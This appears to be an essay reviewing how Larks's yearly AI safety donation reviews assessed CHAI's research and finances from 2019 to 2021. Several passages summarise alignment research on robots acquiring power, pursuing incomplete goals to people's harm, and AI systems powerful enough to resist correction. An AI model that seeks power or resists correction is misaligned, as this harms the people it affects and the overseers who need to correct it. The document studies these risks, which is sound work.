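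Shah and colleagues inferred people's preferences by simulating what they might have done before the robot arrived. Larks thought the central idea was a good insight, since people easily forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. He didn't discuss how much the robot has to know before it can make these inferences. If someone put a vase there five minutes ago, the fact that it's still intact is very weak evidence that people want to keep it that way. A robot that ignores how much effort cleaning takes might also wrongly conclude that people want a dusty room.

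*Conservative Agency* (Turner and colleagues, 2019), the other paper Larks called excellent, proposes a way to protect the vase without learning anyone's preferences. The robot has a main goal and several other goals, which its designers can pick at random. It receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve those other goals, compared with doing nothing.

Suppose the robot earns 10 by taking a short route that breaks the vase and 9 by walking around it. It has three extra goals and could score 5 on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase lowers one of those scores to 2, so the average change is 1, while walking around changes none of them. If the designers subtract a penalty of twice the average change, the short route is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the robot walks around. If they subtract only half the average change, the short route is worth 9.5 and the robot breaks the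 vase. The designers have to choose the size of the penalty well, since one that is too large could also stop the robot from doing anything useful.

Larks was surprised that random goals worked, and couldn't see why Armstrong and Mindermann's result didn't apply to the method. It doesn't apply because it is about inferring values from behaviour, which this robot never tries to do. Larks came closer to an explanation when he suggested that the method relied on drives shared by many goals. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so the robot would lose 6 points for an action that raised all three scores from 5 to 8. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so the penalty discourages the robot from acquiring it. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes a similar hope, that researchers could penalise something like power whatever the AI's true goal is.

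The remaining two papers were about AIs working with people. Carroll and colleagues trained one AI only with copies of itself and another on a model of how humans play. The second cooperated better with people, because the first had never practised with a partner that made human mistakes. Larks thought this work would be useful if methods such as CIRL turned out to be valuable. Chan and colleagues studied how an AI could help someone who is still finding out what they like. Larks reported that the AI sometimes improved the results if it understood how the person was learning.

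He gave Russell's book *Human Compatible* only a few lines, calling it a well-written introduction for the intelligent layman with a good opening discussion of intelligence and agency. He also said in that review that he tended to give less credit for books sold at market prices, because sales already reward the author. The book therefore probably counted for little in his assessment of CHAI, though it may have reached many more people than the papers.

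### The 2019 decision

Larks printed fuller accounts for CHAI in 2019:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spent in 2018 | $1.45m |
| Spent in 2019 | $2.0m |
| Planned for 2020 | $2.15m |
| Cash and pledged funding | $4.65m |
| Runway | 2.2 years |

The division is right (4.65 ÷ 2.15 = 2.16). But a year earlier Larks had put CHAI's 2019 budget at about $3m, and he didn't mention that it had spent about a third less than that. With a $3m budget for 2020, the same reserves would have lasted 1.6 years. CHAI's long runway therefore partly reflected slower growth than it had planned, and a donor might have wanted to know whether it was struggling to hire.

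The accounts may also leave out some research costs. BERI supplied university groups, including CHAI, with help such as engineers and assistants, whom universities found hard to hire. If BERI paid for any of this itself, CHAI's output looks cheaper in Larks's comparison than it was.

Larks donated to CHAI again, but with more reservations. Its output still impressed him, and he thought it might be good at working with mainstream researchers. But he wrote that its reserves made funding less urgent and that a considerable part of its work was on near-term issues. He donated anyway because he saw few other ways to fund technical safety research. He thought DeepMind and OpenAI did excellent work but didn't need small donors, and he wasn't convinced that the Future of Humanity Institute needed more money.

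MIRI was still keeping most of its work private. Larks called its *Risks from Learned Optimization* excellent, but he again declined to donate because of the secrecy, and he mentioned MIRI's large budget. He planned to support Ought this time, along with GCRI and, for the first time, the Long-Term Future Fund, which let small donors fund projects they couldn't easily find themselves. He had given to CHAI in 2018 mainly because he admired its research, but in 2019 the lack of alternatives mattered more.

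Larks sent CHAI a draft of its section in both years. In 2018 he disclosed that he had friends at CHAI and nine other organisations. He left out that list in 2019 but said that a conflict of interest prevented him from evaluating Open Philanthropy, which had provided most of CHAI's founding money.

No commenter on either review disputed Larks's judgement of CHAI. In 2018 one reader pointed out that the link to Shah's value learning series was wrong, and Larks fixed it. The 2019 comments on reserves were more relevant to his decision. Seth Baum, who ran GCRI, warned that a short runway could put off senior people with families and mortgages. Another commenter thought that organisations with longer runways would be under less pressure to produce work that looks impressive quickly. Both are reasons for a research centre to hold more than 18 months of money, but they don't show why a small donor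 should provide it.

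## The 2020 and 2021 reviews: from a planned donation to six years of reserves

Larks discussed ten CHAI works in 2020, including two books. He enjoyed Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which connects present-day worries about machine learning to long-term ones. He had less praise for the new edition of the textbook co-written by Russell, CHAI's founder. Its chapter on ethics and safety mainly covered near-term issues such as discrimination, and Larks thought it didn't really explain why alignment was so important.

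### One person, one machine

Larks wrote most about *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. He called it a "mammoth document" and encouraged readers to attempt it. Critch and Krueger sort research by how many people are delegating work and how many AI systems are doing it. The off-switch game has one person and one system. Critch and Krueger question whether solving that case is enough, and also consider cases with several people, several systems or both.

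Suppose two companies fish the same lake, and each has an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. If both hold back, each company earns 10 a year. If only one overfishes, it earns 12 and the other earns 5. If both overfish, each earns 6. Whatever the other company does, each AI earns more for its owner by overfishing, so both companies end up with 6 when they could have had 10.

Larks also reported the argument that profit-seeking companies are likely to solve the case of one person and one machine anyway. He had applied a similar test to papers since 2016. The argument seems weaker for the most dangerous faults. A company will fix a fault its customers complain about, but may never notice one that appears only when a system is powerful enough to resist correction.

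In a separate blog post, Critch rated value learning, which includes much of CHAI's work on inverse reinforcement learning, as not very useful for preventing an existential catastrophe. He rated research on how people and robots interact much higher. Larks had long considered value learning close to the core of the problem. He found Critch's analysis detailed and sophisticated but didn't say whether it had changed his view of CHAI's main line of research. He thought Critch was too credulous about near-term causes such as fairness. He also objected to Critch's reason for supporting GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which was that more regulation was desirable whether or not it was good.

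### Measuring the distance between two goals

Several of the other papers were about learning what people want. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave and co-authors proposed a way to measure how far a learned goal is from the intended one. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because a robot that scores three rooms 1, 2 and 3 will behave just like one that scores them 10, 20 and 30. Their method removes differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, then checks how well the remaining scores correlate. In a simple case:

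distance = √((1 − r) ÷ 2)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. For the two robots above, r is 1 and the distance is 0. If the second robot scores the rooms 1, 3 and 2, r is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. If it scores them 3, 2 and 1, r is −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum.

Larks thought the measure might show how accurately a system had learned its intended goal. He also noticed that two goals could count as the same in one environment and still differ in a larger one. For example, if two robots' goals match in the three rooms tested but differ in a fourth, the measured distance is 0 until the test includes the fourth. This limits how useful the measure is for assessing safety, because the worst failures may happen in situations nobody thought to test.

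Two more papers dealt with mistakes about the options a person has. Bobu and co-authors studied options that are nearly identical. Suppose someone can walk around a table on the left or the right and doesn't care which. A robot that lists nine slightly different routes on the left and one on the right, and assumes she finds all ten equally attractive, will predict a 90% chance that she goes left. If she goes right, it will infer too much from her choice. Treating the nine similar routes as one option lowers the prediction to 50%.

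Freedman and co-authors studied robots that are wrong about which options a person had. If someone takes the stairs because the lift is out of order, a robot that thinks the lift works may conclude that she dislikes lifts. Larks reported that the harm from such mistakes ranged from negligible to as bad as possible, which didn't surprise him much, and that some mistakes even helped.

### Second place for citations

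Larks had a new outside measure of CHAI's output in 2020. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collected research on the safety of transformative AI, including about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 organisations had produced since 2016. Larks reported that CHAI ranked second in citations for technical safety. He ranked both MIRI and OpenAI third, so at least one of his rankings may be wrong.

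Riedel and Deibel divided the credit for each paper equally among the organisations involved. If CHAI and DeepMind produced a paper with 100 citations, each got 50. Larks favoured the first author's organisation, so the two methods could rank organisations differently.

Riedel and Deibel warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper, and that borderline papers can dominate the counts because they have a wider audience. This probably helped CHAI, which worked closely with mainstream machine learning. One commenter thought that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would have appeared even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI, though he considered them great papers and didn't think this was a good reason to exclude them. Riedel acknowledged that the database was probably inconsistent about CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, which all did a lot of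 other research. CHAI's second place is good evidence that other researchers noticed its work, but weaker evidence that the work addressed the dangers Larks's readers wanted to reduce.

The number of technical papers in the database from these organisations also fell, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and CHAI was among those whose output dropped. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall and suspected that some recent papers were missing.

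CHAI also did work that neither Larks nor the database measured well. *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020) has sections on training students, raising public awareness of existential risk, informing world leaders and connecting with China. Larks gave outreach little credit, so most of this work probably had little effect on his assessment.

### The 2020 decision

CHAI spent $1.65m in 2020, about 20% less than planned because of the pandemic. It planned to spend $2.2m in 2021 and had $3.892m in cash and pledges, which gave it a runway of 1.8 years. Larks's guideline of 18 months of reserves came to $3.3m, so CHAI had about $600,000 more than he thought a charity needed.

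He planned a "significant donation" anyway. He thought that, of the places doing first-class technical research, CHAI "could most credibly benefit from more funding". As in 2019, CHAI benefited from a lack of alternatives. He doubted that extra money would help the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind or OpenAI, and he wouldn't endorse MIRI after many years without tangible evidence of its work.

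Larks was a little concerned that Shah, a very strong contributor, was leaving for DeepMind, a move he called unfortunate for CHAI but probably fortunate for the world. He also worried that academic institutions could become "distracted". CHAI's researchers were free to follow their interests, and a donor couldn't be sure those interests would stay close to existential risk.

He planned to donate to the LTFF again and probably to BERI, which could support university research while keeping it focused on the mission. His main concern about BERI was that it was something of a one-man operation. He knew its founder, Critch, well but knew very little about Sawyer Bernath, who now ran it.

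### Would a donation add anything?

One commenter on the 2020 review raised a problem with giving to CHAI directly. They counted 17 organisations in the review and found only four that were publicly asking for donations, later adding the LTFF. CHAI wasn't among them. The commenter suspected that a gift to a university centre might replace money from the university or other donors, or that the centre might face limits on how it could spend the gift. If so, BERI seemed to be the only way to give such centres more. BERI had, for example, employed two machine learning engineers to work with CHAI's researchers.

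A staff member at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk agreed that BERI was a good choice, but replied that university centres, including CHAI, were always open to donations. The staff member didn't say whether other funders would give less as a result. CHAI's donation page was broken at the time, and donors had to phone the university's gift office to give by credit card.

BERI can get around a university's spending rules, but a donation to BERI may still replace other money. Suppose BERI already plans to spend $300,000 on CHAI, and a donor gives it $10,000 for CHAI only. BERI can count the gift towards the $300,000 and spend $10,000 of its other money elsewhere, so CHAI receives no extra money. Larks guessed in 2021 that this effect might be about 100% for small donors. An unrestricted gift makes more sense for someone who likes all the groups BERI supports, especially as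 BERI rarely refused those groups' requests.

The effect of direct gifts to CHAI depended a lot on how much Open Philanthropy was willing to give. Larks wrote that it sometimes limited its support to 50% or 60% of what a charity needed. Small donors would be filling a gap if it did this with CHAI, but would mostly be saving it money if it was willing to pay for whatever CHAI lacked. In his next review, Larks listed a $12m grant from Open Philanthropy to CHAI, which makes the second possibility more likely.

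CHAI would have had enough money in 2021 even without the grant. It spent only $1.25m that year, so its existing $3.9m would have covered its spending and left about $2.6m, or 18 months of its 2022 budget. Larks couldn't have known that it would spend so little, but CHAI had already spent much less than planned in both 2019 and 2020. In hindsight, his 2020 donation probably did little to increase how much research CHAI could do.

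### When a goal leaves something out

Larks discussed twelve CHAI works in 2021. He didn't call any of them excellent, though he used the word for papers from OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, among others. He had moved his praise for the Alignment Newsletter to the DeepMind section, along with his coverage of Shah.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a robot's goal includes only some of the things a person cares about (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021). Suppose a person values two goods, x and y, equally, and her resources limit the amounts to x² + y² ≤ 100. The best choice is about 7.07 of each, for a total of 14.1. A robot that counts only x will choose 10 of x and none of y, for a total of 10. If she started with 6 of each, her total falls from 12 to 10, even though the robot increased x as instructed.

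The loss in this example is small because every unit of y is worth the same, including the last one. It can be much larger if y is something people can't do without, such as clean water. Suppose her welfare is ln x + ln y, so that each loss of y hurts more as y becomes scarce. With 6 of each, her welfare is about 3.6. If the robot uses all the resources and leaves only 0.1 of y, it falls to about 0, and with 0.001 of y it falls to about −4.6. Her welfare falls without limit as y approaches zero.

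Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, a robot that keeps pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually make the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. One remedy is for the person to give the robot a new goal at regular intervals, based on the current situation. In the example, she could tell it to produce more y once she saw that y was running low.

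Larks objected that this remedy requires people to know what the missing goods are. He made the same objection to designing the robot to affect everything outside its goal as little as possible. This is a serious problem, though someone may notice that the water has become dirty even if she never thought to mention water. But she has to notice in time, and the robot has to accept the new goal, so the remedy depends on corrigibility.

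### Competition and extinction

Larks disagreed most with another blog post by Critch, which described futures in which competition forces companies to sacrifice alignment, even though their AI systems are otherwise aligned. In Larks's summary, the companies become extremely good at making profits, then grow too powerful, and people die.

Larks couldn't see how competition would lead from "the best thing in the history of the world" to extinction, because in standard economics perfect competition is very good for consumers. In Critch's scenario, companies become so well defended that people can't control them. Larks thought that companies under such competitive pressure couldn't afford fortified compounds, and that they would be foolish to antagonise humanity, which they had just made extremely rich.

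The best version of the argument Larks could construct was that the companies were exploiting insecure property rights, in which case the solution to AI alignment might turn out to be carbon taxes. In the lake example, nobody owns the fish, so neither company pays for destroying the stock, and a tax on each catch could make overfishing unprofitable. Larks's objection works well while governments can still enforce such a tax, but much less well if the companies have become more powerful than governments. Critch still needed to explain how they would become that powerful, which was the step Larks found confusing.

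### Learning more from people, and looking inside networks

Laidlaw and Russell argued that people's choices can reveal more when the outcomes are uncertain. If someone picks tea over coffee, an observer learns only which she prefers. If she picks a 70% chance of tea, and otherwise nothing, over a guaranteed coffee, the observer learns that coffee is worth less than 70% as much to her as tea. Gates and co-authors looked for similar information in how long people take to answer. Larks didn't know of anyone who had suggested using this "free" evidence of how strong a preference is before.

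Lindner and co-authors extended the earlier work on learning preferences from a room with an intact vase. They aimed to make the method work in more realistic settings, where a robot can't calculate every possible past exactly. Lee and co-authors had AI systems explore on their own first, to make better use of people's limited time for giving feedback. Larks pointed out that this exploration was presumably unsafe.

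Filan and co-authors searched neural networks for groups of neurons connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. They found more of this grouping in trained networks than in randomly generated ones. A follow-up by Hod and co-authors proposed automatic tests of whether such a group performs a task that people would recognise. If this works, researchers might be able to understand a large network one part at a time. This approach differed from inferring people's goals, and it shows how CHAI's research had broadened since Larks's first reviews.

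### The $12m grant and the 2021 decision

Open Philanthropy's grant changed CHAI's finances completely:

| | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending for the year | $2.15m | $2.2m |
| Actual spending | $1.65m | $1.25m |
| Planned for the next year | $2.2m | $1.75m |
| Cash and pledged funding | $3.892m | $11m |
| Runway, as printed | 1.8 years | 6.2 years |

At $1.75m a year, reserves of $11m would last 6.3 years, slightly longer than the figure Larks printed, though he thought they would last closer to five years if CHAI grew. His guide of 18 months' reserves came to about $2.6m, so CHAI had more than four times that amount. Adding the $12m grant to the previous year's $3.9m and subtracting 2021 spending gives about $14.6m, which is more than the $11m in reserves. Larks didn't explain the difference, but he may have counted only part of the grant.

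Lower spending also made CHAI's reserves last longer. At its planned 2021 budget of $2.2m, $11m would have lasted five years. Larks attributed the low spending to the pandemic, which is plausible, but CHAI had also underspent in 2019, before the pandemic. If it was struggling to hire, more donations might not have helped.

Larks donated to the LTFF in 2021 and said BERI would probably have been his second choice. He thought the LTFF's support for individual safety researchers was extremely valuable, and wanted it to have enough money for skilled people to make a career out of its grants. Its public reporting had been weak that year, but he was satisfied with what it had shown him privately.

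His explanation didn't mention CHAI. He wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had strong financing for their plans, while others didn't disclose enough for him to evaluate them. CHAI had given him its accounts and was not a company, so he probably ruled it out because of its reserves. One commenter asked which research organisation Larks would have chosen if the LTFF, BERI and similar groups had not been options. An answer would have shown whether he still ranked CHAI's research as highly as he had in 2020.

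On these figures, CHAI could have kept going without new donations until early 2028, or until about the end of 2026 if it grew as Larks thought it might.
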